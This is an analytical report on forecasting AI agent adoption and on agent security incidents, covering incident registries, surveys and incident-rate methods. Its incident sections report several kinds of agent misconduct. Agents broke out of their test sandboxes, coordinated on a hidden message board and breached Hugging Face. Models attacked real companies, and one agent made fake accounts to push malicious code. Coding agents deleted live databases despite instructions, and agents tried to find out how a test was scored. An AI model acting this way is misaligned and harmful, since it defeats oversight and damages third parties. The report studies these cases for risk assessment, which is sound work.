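### How errors grow with the horizon

A single failed forecast could be bad luck. The largest systematic test of simple trend forecasts is Farmer and Lafond's *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), which studied the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each forecast, they picked a date in the past, used only the five most recent yearly cost changes up to that date, and compared the forecast with what happened. This method, called hindcasting, produced 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

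In their basic model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a steady trend plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate. A bad year leaves the cost permanently higher than it would have been, and the next year starts from there. If *h* is the number of years ahead, *m* the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and *s* the typical size of a yearly shock, then

expected squared error = *s*² × (*h* + *h*²/*m*)

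The first term, *h*, comes from future shocks, which would cause forecast errors even if the forecaster knew the trend exactly. The second comes from estimating the trend from a short record. A small error in the estimated trend is added again every year, so its contribution to the squared forecast error grows with the square of the horizon.

The two terms are equal when *h* = *m*. Most of the error comes from unforeseeable events when *h* is smaller than *m*, and from the shortness of the record when *h* is larger.

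For solar panels, the typical yearly shock was about 15%. A typical forecast based on five yearly changes would be off by a factor of about 1.2 after one year, 1.6 after five and 2.3 after ten. Real errors are somewhat larger, because a shock in one year tends to carry over into the next and because the forecaster also has to estimate *s*. To account for having to estimate *s*, Farmer and Lafond multiply the expected squared error (measured in units of the estimated shock) by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), which doubles it when there are five changes. The formula gives no usable answer with three or fewer changes, and Claude Code's two readings provide only one.

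After these adjustments, the forecast errors for very different technologies and horizons followed much the same distribution. This is good evidence that forecasters can give a realistic error range for a trend forecast even when nobody understands what causes the trend.

It is less clear how far this result applies to agents, because the test used costs rather than adoption figures. A cost can keep falling by 10% a year for decades, but an adoption share has to level off, and the formula doesn't account for that. Farmer and Lafond also dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies because the costs of those 13 showed no significant improvement over the full record. A forecaster at the time would not have known which ones to drop, so the test probably makes extending a trend look slightly more reliable than it is.

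In their data, technologies that improved faster had larger shocks, and the relationship was nearly linear. At an improvement rate of 10% a year, the fitted line gives yearly shocks of about 10%, and at 50% a year, about 40%. If adoption behaves similarly, the curves for the agents whose use is growing fastest are the hardest to extend.

Agreement between two forecasting models offers limited reassurance, because the same unexpected change may make both wrong. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), compared forecasts based on trends over time with forecasts based on experience curves, which relate a product's cost to how much of it manufacturers have made so far. The two methods' errors nearly always had the same sign and a similar size.

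### What firms expect of themselves

A forecaster can ask firms about their plans instead of fitting a curve. The U.S. Census Bureau's survey also asks firms whether they expect to use AI in six months. *AI Expectations and Outcomes* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) compares those expectations with actual use six months later, using survey data from 2023 to 2026.

*Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' summary of Highfill and Samuels' paper, shows that firms' predictions of their AI use came within two percentage points of actual use on average. Accuracy varied greatly between industries. Firms at first adopted AI more slowly than they had expected, then briefly faster, and more recently at about the expected rate. Highfill and Samuels call this a learning curve, although according to the summary, confirming one will take a longer data series.

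An error of two points is large given how low AI use was for most of this period. Under the survey's old wording, use rose by 3.9 points in the year to September 2025, or about two points in six months, so a six-month forecast of no change would have been wrong by about as much that year. The errors also changed direction, so lowering firms' expectations to correct for the errors in the first surveys would have made the next forecasts worse.

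These expectations cover AI of any kind, and no comparable test exists for agents or for hours of use. Firms would probably forecast those less accurately, because a manager can plan to buy a tool but can hardly know how many hours employees will run it.

### How far ahead to go

Extrapolation can still be useful. Assuming that nothing will change is also a forecast, and it would have been very wrong for the number of commits in 2026. The choice of curve matters little over short periods, as the forecasts for May show, and many decisions need only a rough range.

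In March, a forecaster could have run the logistic curves with ceilings of 10%, 20% and 100%, added a flat line at 4.5%, and given a range of 4.5% to 55% for the end of the year. Even at 4.5%, a company would want a procedure for reviewing agent-written code. But the range is too wide to justify hiring reviewers on the assumption that agents will write half the code, so a company about to do that should wait for more data.

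Even that range may not have extended low enough, since many of the November estimates are below 4.5%. The ceilings covered uncertainty about how many people would adopt Claude Code, but not the chance that other commits would multiply or that the marks would become less reliable. Forecast ranges should include the possibility that a share falls and, when they are for a count of marked commits, allow for changes in marking.

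As a rule of thumb, the evidence supports extending a curve about as far ahead as the consistent record goes back. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, uncertainty about the trend becomes the main source of error at that point, and the forecasts in the commit example already differ threefold there. For coding agents, the limit is around six months from the March reading, or two or three months if the figure must be within about 30%. Firms' own expectations have been tested up to six months ahead, but for AI use in general.

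These forecasts are for two and five years ahead. At that distance, a curve fitted to today's figures mostly reproduces the ceiling the forecaster assumed. The ceiling therefore has to be estimated from other evidence, such as how many jobs involve work an agent could do, or how far earlier tools spread among the same firms. It should be a range. The forecaster should also record the unit and the source of the final count at the start, because in 2026 the choice between counting commits and counting pull requests determined whether a forecast looked clearly wrong or nearly right.

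## What security incidents involving AI agents are on record?

Researchers and security companies have collected several hundred public reports of AI agent incidents, but many of these describe harm that could have happened and didn't. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, gathered 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. Only 184 of them, or 38%, involved what they call realized harm, in which a real person or organization suffered a consequence. Whether a record involved harm depended largely on how the event came to light:

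| How the event became public | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the real world | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Product flaw that its finder disclosed | 199 | 2 |
| Demonstration by researchers | 86 | 3 |

The 487 records include incidents with driverless vehicles and people who acted on bad AI advice. In 336 of them, a generative AI system itself took the action, and 81 of those (24%) involved harm. Of the 81, 44 were attacks or misuse, 34 were failures with no attacker, and 3 were flaws or demonstrations. One independent research website was the first source for 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved harm. Excluding them would raise the share with harm to 31%, so the percentage partly reflects how much a few researchers publish.

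Other collections have quite different totals. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) analyzes 695 incidents, excluding research findings about undeployed systems. Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a report for the security company Cyera, found 344 cases relevant to businesses, 188 of them with no outside attacker. Manifold Security lists only 59 incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* These collections overlap and count different things, so a forecaster can't add up their totals. They are more useful as a source of individual cases.

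### Agents misled by what they read

The best-known prompt injection flaw in an agent-like product is the one in Microsoft 365 Copilot described earlier, which became public in June 2025. Kumar and colleagues class it as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer, although the title of a paper about the flaw calls it a "real-world exploit".

A near miss followed in July 2026, when Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well agents could carry out cyberattacks. One agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) reports that a human maintainer spotted the attempt and refused to approve the code. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the agent created fake accounts and messaged real people to persuade them, or their AI coding assistants, to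 run the code. So an agent may also write the misleading text that another agent reads.

These cases show that the attack can work, but they provide little evidence of how often it does. The lack of confirmed victims is only weak evidence of safety, since a company might never find out that its agent had sent out a customer list.

### Malicious add-ons and packages

Attackers can also hide harmful code in something that an agent or its user installs. Early in 2026, attackers did this with "skills", which are add-ons for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can operate a person's computer.

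Two larger campaigns followed in May and June. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* summarizes a review by OWASP, a software-security organization, of the self-spreading malware Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma. The malware exploited software development systems and the configuration files of coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor. The first campaign compromised more than 170 software packages. OpenAI confirmed that this campaign reached two employees' devices and that the attackers stole a limited amount of login material. The second campaign put backdoors in 32 Red Hat packages and led GitHub to disable 73 Microsoft code repositories.

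This was real harm in ordinary use, but its extent is unclear. The 170 packages had more than 518 million downloads in total. That figure indicates how popular the packages were, and it probably includes many automatic and repeat downloads, so the number of victims could be far smaller. Kumar and colleagues would give a whole campaign one record, however many packages or people it affected. It is also hard to tell how much of the damage was due to agents, because attackers were poisoning software packages long before agents existed.

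### Data lost or leaked without an attacker

Agents have also done damage while trying to do ordinary work. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software-building platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database. Kumar and colleagues note that it did so during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions not to change anything.

A similar case in April 2026 had clearer consequences. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost its production database and backups in nine seconds. According to ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, founder Jer Crane reported the deletion on X and said the coding tool Cursor had been running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Halamish and Tokarev add that the agent was supposed to be working in a test environment but acted on the live system after a problem with its login details. Rental firms lost access to reservations and customer records.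 Recovery took more than two days and relied partly on a three-month-old backup, so some recent data was permanently lost.

Large companies have had such failures too. Halamish and Tokarev report that a cost-analysis system at Amazon Web Services was down for about 13 hours in 2025 after an agent decided to delete and recreate part of a live environment.

The evidence for other deletions is weaker. A developer said that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 working files in under two minutes, but TechRadar's *'I broke something'* traces the story to a Reddit post that has since disappeared. In October 2026 an agent reportedly wiped the finished edit of a television season, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. A forecaster should give such stories less weight than cases the affected company has confirmed.

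Some leaks involved no attacker, including the 13,000 screenshots and the three weeks of exposed passwords mentioned earlier. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its agents posted 53 images from users to public hosting sites, according to AI Central's *The Tireless Threat*. The company can't tell which users the images belonged to, so it can't notify them.

A March 2026 case at Meta is harder to classify. An agent posted technical advice on an internal forum without approval from the employee using it. A second employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and opened large amounts of company and user data to engineers who had no permission to see it. Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* reports that the exposure lasted almost two hours. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating but said that "no user data was mishandled", so it may have been a near miss for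 users. Meta also pointed out that the agent only gave an answer and a person made the change.

Halamish and Tokarev's larger collection suggests that deletion is the most common kind of reported damage. They count 65 cases of deleted data or code, 30 of disrupted services, 23 of hidden errors in data or results, and 19 of financial harm. I would treat these figures as rough. With 59 access-control failures and 22 leaks, they add up to 218, which matches neither the 188 cases without an attacker nor the full 344. Three of the 19 financial cases are bills of exactly $47,000 for agents stuck in loops, and these could be one story retold. Halamish and Tokarev also list 3.7 million customer records exposed by a Sears chatbot service, but they attribute the leak to a publicly accessible database or connection, so it could have happened without an agent.

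### Attackers using agents

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company reported the campaign that November and said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. According to Blaze Media's *'Unprecedented'*, the agent carried out 80–90% of the tactical work, although people still had to check its results because it sometimes made things up. Some of the attacks succeeded, but the article does not give the number of victims or the size of any losses.

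Anthropic could report this case because the attackers used its service. A group running a downloaded model on its own computers would leave no record with the developer, and its victims might notice only that the intruder was unusually fast. The number of known cases therefore depends partly on which models attackers choose.

An intrusion in July 2026 shows how difficult it can be to identify the attacker. Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an autonomous agent system that had broken into part of the company. Hugging Face didn't know which model was behind the attack, and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own and had been taking a test. Until then, anyone classifying the incident would reasonably have listed it as criminals using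 an agent.

### Tests that reached real systems

OpenAI had been testing how well its models could break into practice software, with some of the models' usual safeguards turned off. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

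The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets, but it had to rebuild compromised machines and replace login credentials. Its disclosure doesn't include the cost of that work.

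OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team saw an agent use a message board and reach the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know about the board or understand its significance. They cleared it only as a side effect of other repairs, and agents had built a new one by July 8. In this case, a near miss preceded a more serious incident of the same kind in the same organization by about six weeks, but one case can't show how often that happens.

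OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. It later found a fourth. In all four, the prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open:

- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026 after it was unable to abandon its task.
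- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. Over four runs, it obtained login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
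- An internal research model broke into one company's application, then stopped when it realized that the target was real.

Anthropic had reached two affected organizations by the end of July, and neither had noticed anything. Without the review, these incidents would probably have gone unrecorded.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the model, but it later concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to dismiss evidence that their targets were real. A forecaster who recorded the cause as "configuration error" in July would have had to revise it within weeks. The connection mistake is easy to fix, but the behavior may recur in other settings. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models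 did so about 30% of the time.

Other testers have found similar behavior. Google disclosed in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems during a test in May, AI Central reports. Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. In AISI's July tests, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) quotes AISI as saying the attempts were unsuccessful and that it knew of no real-world harm.

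The tests asked agents to hack, usually with safeguards reduced, so they are poor evidence of how often an office agent would do the same. Lowenstein Sandler notes that none of the OpenAI, Anthropic or AISI incidents happened in ordinary commercial use. Anthropic says the safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents. Even so, the harm to outsiders was real, and Hugging Face had to clean up an intrusion.

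The boundary between testing and other work is also less clear than it appears from these cases. AI Central describes how OpenAI agents working on research tasks tried to extract data from an Australian health agency and other organizations. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that one agent had accessed non-public files in a Medicare statistics database. OpenAI notified the Australian authorities three months after detecting the activity.

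### Surveys of organizations

Surveys suggest that incidents are far more common than the public record shows. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, and the company Token Security surveyed 418 people. In results published in April 2026, 65% said agents had caused at least one cybersecurity incident at their organization in the past year. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms* lists exposed data, disrupted operations and financial losses among the effects.

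If the survey's 418 respondents each came from a different organization, about 272 organizations had an incident. That is more than the 188 cases without an attacker that Halamish and Tokarev found in nearly three years of public reports. According to Claw Times, 35% reported financial losses. If that is a share of the affected organizations, about 95 lost money, compared with 19 public cases of financial harm. Most incidents may well go unreported, as Halamish and Tokarev believe. Respondents may also be counting events too small to be published. The survey doesn't list the incidents, so it can't be used to tell these explanations apart.

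The definition of an incident greatly affects how many are counted. In a survey by the security company Cequence and the research firm EMA, 65% of respondents had seen an agent act outside its permitted scope. That total combines the 29% who reported a measurable impact and the 36% who reported near misses.

The Cloud Security Alliance also got a lower result when it surveyed 445 IT and security professionals for Zenity, a company that sells tools to govern agents and commissioned the study. Claw Times reports that 47% had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, since either survey would have a margin of error of about five percentage points if its sample were random. "Involving an agent" also sounds broader than "caused by an agent", which should have raised this survey's figure. The difference more likely comes from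 who answered or from the exact questions.

Other surveys report higher figures. ServiceNow, a business-software company, published figures of 88% for the UK and 92% for India. Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026) reports that 98% of organizations have had a "disruptive" agent-related incident. Rubrik, which sells data backup and recovery, supported that research. "Disruptive" can cover a brief interruption as well as a breach, and the survey question wasn't limited to the past year.

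Survey sponsors such as Rubrik, Token Security and Zenity sell protection against the problem, so they benefit from high figures. This can influence which questions a survey includes and which results its sponsor headlines, though it doesn't make the answers false. The registries have a similar conflict of interest, because Cyera sells data security, and Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

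The samples can't represent businesses in general. Only 17% to 20% of US firms used AI of any kind in the first months of 2026, according to the Census Bureau, so 65% of firms can hardly have had incidents with their own agents. The surveys seem to have reached mainly organizations that already use agents heavily, and often people whose job is to look for security problems.

Even a perfect sample would leave another difficulty. A question about "at least one incident" counts an organization once, whether it had one incident or fifty. Suppose that incidents strike independently and that every organization expects the same number, *m*, in a year. The share with at least one is then

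1 − e^(−*m*)

A result of 65% implies about 1.05 incidents per organization, and 98% implies about 3.9. The second figure is nearly four times the first, although the percentages are much closer. Organizations differ in practice, so these figures are only illustrations, but they show why such surveys become less informative as agents spread. Once nearly every organization has had an incident, the share can't rise much further, even if incidents become ten times as common.

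### Missing losses and missing use

The largest gap in the record is the financial cost of incidents. Kumar and colleagues left financial losses out of their analysis because too few sources reported them. For most of the confirmed cases above, sources give a number of files, servers or hours, but no amount of money. AI Central cites an IBM estimate that breaches involving "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that employees use without approval, cost an average of $5.39 million. That estimate covers much more than agents, including employees who paste confidential data into a chatbot, so using it to measure the severity of an agent incident would be a guess.

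Companies also leave out details that would help a forecaster judge whether an incident could happen again. IT Brew reports that in Manifold's 59 cases, only 24% of disclosures fully explained the root cause and 12% gave the exact model and version. The median delay between the first harmful action and disclosure was 70 days, so many incidents from this autumn have probably not been disclosed yet.

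The other gap is that nobody has published the number of agent-hours behind the deletions, leaks or attacks in ordinary use, so the 65 deletions in the Cyera report could mean a low rate or a high one. Claude Code alone made about 2.6 million public commits in one week of March 2026, which suggests that reported deletions are rare for the amount of work agents do. Unreported deletions could change that estimate a great deal, and Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), the public site for Kumar and colleagues' collection, warns that its counts reflect who publishes.

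For some of the tests, the total number of runs is known, so an incident rate can be calculated. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 4 in 100,000. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) reports that agents at AISI took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 in 100. The AISI rate is nearly 2,000 times as high, but AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and it counted attempts, while Anthropic counted successful break-ins. Since AISI described its agents' attempts as unsuccessful, its rate under Anthropic's definition would be close to zero. Neither rate can be used to estimate how often an agent that answers a company's email would cause an incident.

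## Do rising incident counts mean rising risk?

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 for 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The yearly total stayed below 100 until 2022. The database added 257 entries between February and July 2026. These figures cover all kinds of AI, from deepfake scams to robotaxis, and only a small share of the incidents involve agents.

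A higher count could mean that AI has become more dangerous, that people use it more, or that more of what goes wrong gets reported:

*recorded incidents = exposure × incident rate × share of incidents reported*

The same 55% rise fits very different changes in the incident rate, depending on what happened to the other two factors (the changes in use and reporting here are invented):

| Change in use | Change in share reported | Implied change in incident rate |
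|---|---|---|
| none | none | +55% |
| +50% | none | +4% |
| +100% | none | −22% |
| +50% | +50% | −31% |
| +20% | −20% | +62% |

Reporting can also get worse, as the last row shows. For example, newspapers may stop covering invented quotations in court filings once such quotations become routine.

A survey of businesses by Stanford HAI and McKinsey produced different results from the database. The share of organizations reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among organizations that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%, but this group is a small part of the sample, so some of the increase may be noise.

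### Late entries and editors' choices

An incident appears in the AI Incident Database only after someone reports it and an editor adds it, and this delay is called the reporting lag. The Meta case from March 2026, in which an agent's bad advice led an employee to expose internal data, is the first of 148 entries added between May and July. Of the first 122 of these, 72 concern events from 2026, 37 concern events from 2025, 10 concern earlier events and three have no date.

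Those 37 late entries alone would raise a 2025 total of 362 by about 10%. The most recent year therefore tends to look too safe at first, and recorded incidents may really have grown by more than 55% from 2024 to 2025. The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page has a chart of reporting lag, but it covers only the time from an incident to its first published report and leaves out the wait for an editor.

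Incident counts also depend on where editors look. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes noticing AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election and then searching local news for earlier cases. At least 15 entries in the May–July batch came from Kosovo, compared with 11 in the whole category for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Atherton warns against using such clusters to measure how often harm occurs. Several agent incidents from late July also missed the batch's cutoff, so a quarterly count would have left them out while they were in the news.

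The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* avoids the editorial bottleneck by collecting incidents automatically from news in many languages, but its headline total also includes hazards, such as warnings. It listed about 18,935 items around November 10, 2026, and about 19,565 by December 2. That pace of roughly 860 a month is twice the peak of 435 that Stanford HAI reports for January, but the January figure excludes hazards. Of the monitor's 17 newest items in early December, 9 were hazards, including Elon Musk's warning that AI could cause human extinction.

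The OECD adds that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This comparison adjusts for growth in coverage of AI, but not for growth in its use.

### Correcting a count in three steps

Health agencies have long had to track diseases from late and incomplete reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies these agencies' methods to AI incidents.

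The first step corrects for reporting lag. The researchers use past incidents to estimate what share normally becomes public within one month, two months and so on, then scale up the counts for the latest months. For example, if the database lists 12 incidents for last month and 60% of incidents usually become public within a month, the corrected count is 12/0.6 = 20.

Next they divide the corrected count by exposure. If the corrected count for last month is 20 and people used the system for 4 million hours, the rate is 5 incidents per million hours. If the same month a year earlier had 10 incidents in 1 million hours, the rate then was 10 per million. Over the year, the raw count rose from 10 to 12 and the corrected count doubled, but the rate halved.

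The third step adjusts for media attention, which they measure by how often people search Google for the topic. If the database usually records 25% more incidents for the same amount of use when interest is this high, the 20 incidents become 16, and the rate falls to 4 per million hours. (All these numbers are invented.)

The third adjustment is the most doubtful, because attention can be a result of harm as well as a cause of reporting. A wave of serious incidents will lead more people to search Google, and a model that treats those searches as hype will then remove part of a real increase. Attention and incident counts can also increase each other. Abraham and colleagues describe how the database published a blog post calling deepfake fraud "a default business model", and four days later the Guardian reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale.

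After these corrections, a statistical model sorts each month into one of six phases. The phases run from no recorded incidents, through rapid expansion, to rare incidents and working safety measures.

### The test on self-driving cars

To check whether corrected media counts are reliable, researchers need a complete count to compare them with. California has a nearly complete count of self-driving car collisions. Companies testing the cars there must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days and their total autonomous mileage every year, or face penalties.

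Abraham and colleagues compared monthly collision counts from the DMV with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, which come from media reports. They report an overlap of 85 months, but their stated dates, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74. The database recorded 0 to 4 incidents a month, while the DMV recorded up to 22 collisions.

The correlation between the two series was 0.123, where 0 means they were unrelated and 1 means they rose and fell together perfectly. Shifting the media series by two months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation only to 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

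The phases matched no better, with the two series putting a month in the same phase 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Much of this disagreement was unavoidable because the database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, a phase that never occurred in the DMV series. Agreement therefore could not have exceeded 46%. Even if every entry is accurate, a record this sparse is a poor guide to monthly changes.

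Media coverage can make measured risk rise even when reported incidents fall. In October 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But measured risk in the media-based series rose slightly over the following six months, because the suspension was widely covered.

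Adjusting for mileage changes the apparent trend. From December 2020 to November 2024, companies reported 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, and the database recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. Monthly counts were flat, but the rate per mile fell at a pace that would roughly halve it over the four years. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that incidents continued because of growing use rather than growing danger.

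That reading is plausible but weakly supported. The trend had a p-value of 0.274, so even if the true rate were constant, random variation would produce a slope at least this steep about a quarter of the time. Also, the miles are from California only, while the incidents come from several places and include allegations about how Tesla described its driver-assistance software. Dividing California's mandatory collision reports by California's miles would be a cleaner test.

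A rate per mile also counts every incident equally. When Abraham and colleagues weighted incidents by severity, they found weak evidence of an upward trend (p = 0.078). But their severity scale was poorly suited to this purpose, because it reflects national-security impact and did not rate even known fatal crashes as severe.

The researchers conclude that a model can't identify the phases from media counts alone, and that experts should interpret the incidents using what they know about the industry. To demonstrate this, they read the database's reports and identified three turning points in California: Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. These do mark large changes in how many cars were on the road. But the researchers assume that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so that miles driven determine the number of incidents. A forecaster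 can't use that assumption to test whether the incident rate is rising, because it already rules out a rise. The assumption would be even riskier for agents, whose models and permissions can change within months.

### Deepfakes, where nobody counts the use

Abraham and colleagues' second case covers 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. No regulator records how many deepfakes people make, so they used GitHub stars as a substitute for exposure. They added up the stars of eight popular deepfake and voice-cloning projects and halved each star's weight every two years, since old tools fall out of use.

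With this adjustment, they found that risk jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months, although the raw count didn't surge until 2023. They link the jump to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but according to their own appendix, Roop's use exploded in 2023. Other settings move the jump to September 2021 or February 2022. The finding that deepfake incidents went from rare to routine looks solid, but the date of the change looks uncertain.

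Stars are a weak measure of use. Starring a project takes almost no effort and shows only that someone was interested. That person may have made a thousand videos with it or none, and star counts miss people who use commercial apps.

The choice of measure matters most at the end of the series. The database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month from February to September 2025, the most in any period Abraham and colleagues examined. But risk adjusted for stars and media attention was back near its long-run average. They leave open whether deepfakes had become safer per use or stars had simply grown faster than incidents.

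They also contrast who could respond to self-driving car accidents and who could respond to deepfakes. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, Uber suspended testing within nine days, and regulators knew which companies to call. Thousands of people had copied the deepfake tools before any authority took an interest, so no one could recall the tools. On this account, a high incident rate is more likely to fall when a few operators control the technology.

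The general argument is persuasive, but their statistical evidence is weak. They report that measured deepfake risk dropped sharply after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020, and that later international agreements had no such effect. But the database was recording only about 0.3 deepfake incidents a month then, so each three-month window in the comparison would have held about one incident, and a single extra report could have changed the result. A similar comparison shows risk rising just as sharply after Facebook launched a contest to detect deepfakes, although the contest is very unlikely to have caused more deepfakes.

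Agents fall between the two cases. A few companies run the most capable ones and could restrict them within hours, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

### A forecast of 6 to 11 times more incidents

In January 2026 a team from a forecasting hackathon projected that the number of incidents recorded each year would be 6 to 11 times higher by 2030. They used yearly totals from the AI Incident Database and a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts of separate events. A model of this type with one change of slope has the form

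log(expected incidents) = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × max(0, *t* − 2021)

where *t* is the year. Before 2021 the expected count grows by a factor of e^*b* each year, and afterwards by e^(*b*+*c*). The team added the change of slope because recorded incidents had started to climb faster around 2021. They gave recent years extra weight and ran many simulations to get a range.

The model assumes that incidents occur independently, but news coverage tends to make them cluster. In Abraham and colleagues' deepfake data, counts varied 1.85 times as much as a Poisson model predicts. The hackathon team used past forecast errors to widen their range, which should correct for some of this extra variation.

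In backtests, the team used only earlier data to forecast the totals for 2022 to 2024 and compared the model with a simple extension of the recent average. The model did much better in 2024, when incidents surged, but it did not do better every year. If these tests included the 2021 change of slope, they also benefited from hindsight, since a forecaster at the end of 2021 could hardly have known that the faster growth would last.

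The forecast of 6- to 11-fold growth in five years implies growth of 43% to 62% a year. The team started from too low a level, estimating 215 incidents for 2025 by scaling up a partial year, although Booth (2026) reported in TIME that the count had passed the 2024 total by October. The recorded total for 2025 was 362, more than the 308 to 347 incidents that the forecast growth rates would give for 2026.

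The growth rate forecast has held up better so far. The roundups by Atherton (2025) and Atherton (2026) list 101 new entries for August to October 2025 and 108 for the next three months. The following two quarters brought 109 and 148. Additions grew by 23% from one half-year to the next, or about 51% a year, which is in the middle of the forecast range. But nearly all of that growth came in the last quarter, which included the search through Kosovo's news. Over the first three quarters, the annual growth rate was only about 16%. These counts also go by date of entry, while the forecast is for yearly totals, which late additions will keep changing.

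The forecast has no upper limit, though the team acknowledges that incidents would probably level off once adoption is complete. Recorded incidents may level off much sooner. The top of the forecast range is about 2,500 incidents in 2030, or seven a day, and the team says one person compiled half of the database's reports. Unless the database gets more editors or automates their work, its count could flatten while harm continues to grow.

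### What a denominator for agents would look like

California can calculate a collision rate because it requires the same companies to report both collisions and miles driven. Current plans for AI mostly cover incident reports, not figures on use. Australia's planned AI regulator would require companies to report incidents quickly, according to the OECD monitor, and the founder of the AI Incident Database advises governments to start with security incidents. Wei and Heim found that nobody had yet put even incident reporting into practice on a wide scale for AI. Better reporting without figures on use would also make the count jump, and people could easily mistake that for a rise in risk.

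Agent-hours would be a reasonable general measure of use, but each kind of incident has a closer one:

| Incident | Best measure of exposure | Who could count it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes data | commands that can delete or overwrite files | developers of coding agents, cloud providers |
| Agent follows hidden instructions | emails and web pages from strangers that agents read | developers of office agents, email providers |
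| Agent leaks information | messages and files that agents send outside the firm | employers, email providers |
| Agent makes a wrong payment | payments that agents start | banks, payment companies |

The companies that host the leading models are the most obvious candidates to publish usage figures, because requests to those models pass through their computers. They may not want competitors to see their volumes, but they could publish an index that sets January 2026 at 100, which would be enough for a forecaster who needs only the trend. A regulator could also collect the figures in confidence and publish industry totals. Neither approach would cover agents that people run on their own machines, which would need a separate estimate, perhaps from surveys.

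Even with a perfect denominator, a forecaster needs enough incidents to tell a real change in the rate from chance. With 39 self-driving incidents across two periods of equal mileage, the rate would have to fall by almost half to be distinguishable from chance. Detecting a 20% fall in one year would take about 180 incidents in the first year and 145 in the second, all under the same definition and with equally complete reporting. The AI Incident Database falls far short of this for agents, with 11 entries in three months for agents and cybersecurity combined.

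Until someone publishes such figures, forecasters can use public commits to measure exposure for coding agents. They can also count only incidents that nearly always become public, such as long outages at large online services, so that the share of incidents reported stays steady.

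## Do the first flaws found in a piece of software predict later ones?

AI agents have too few recorded incidents to show a trend, but researchers have studied flaws in ordinary software for more than twenty years. Their work suggests that after people find the first flaw, they usually find more, often a little faster. The pace depends on how hard people search as well as on how many flaws there are, so neither a quiet first year nor an early burst of findings is a good measure of danger.

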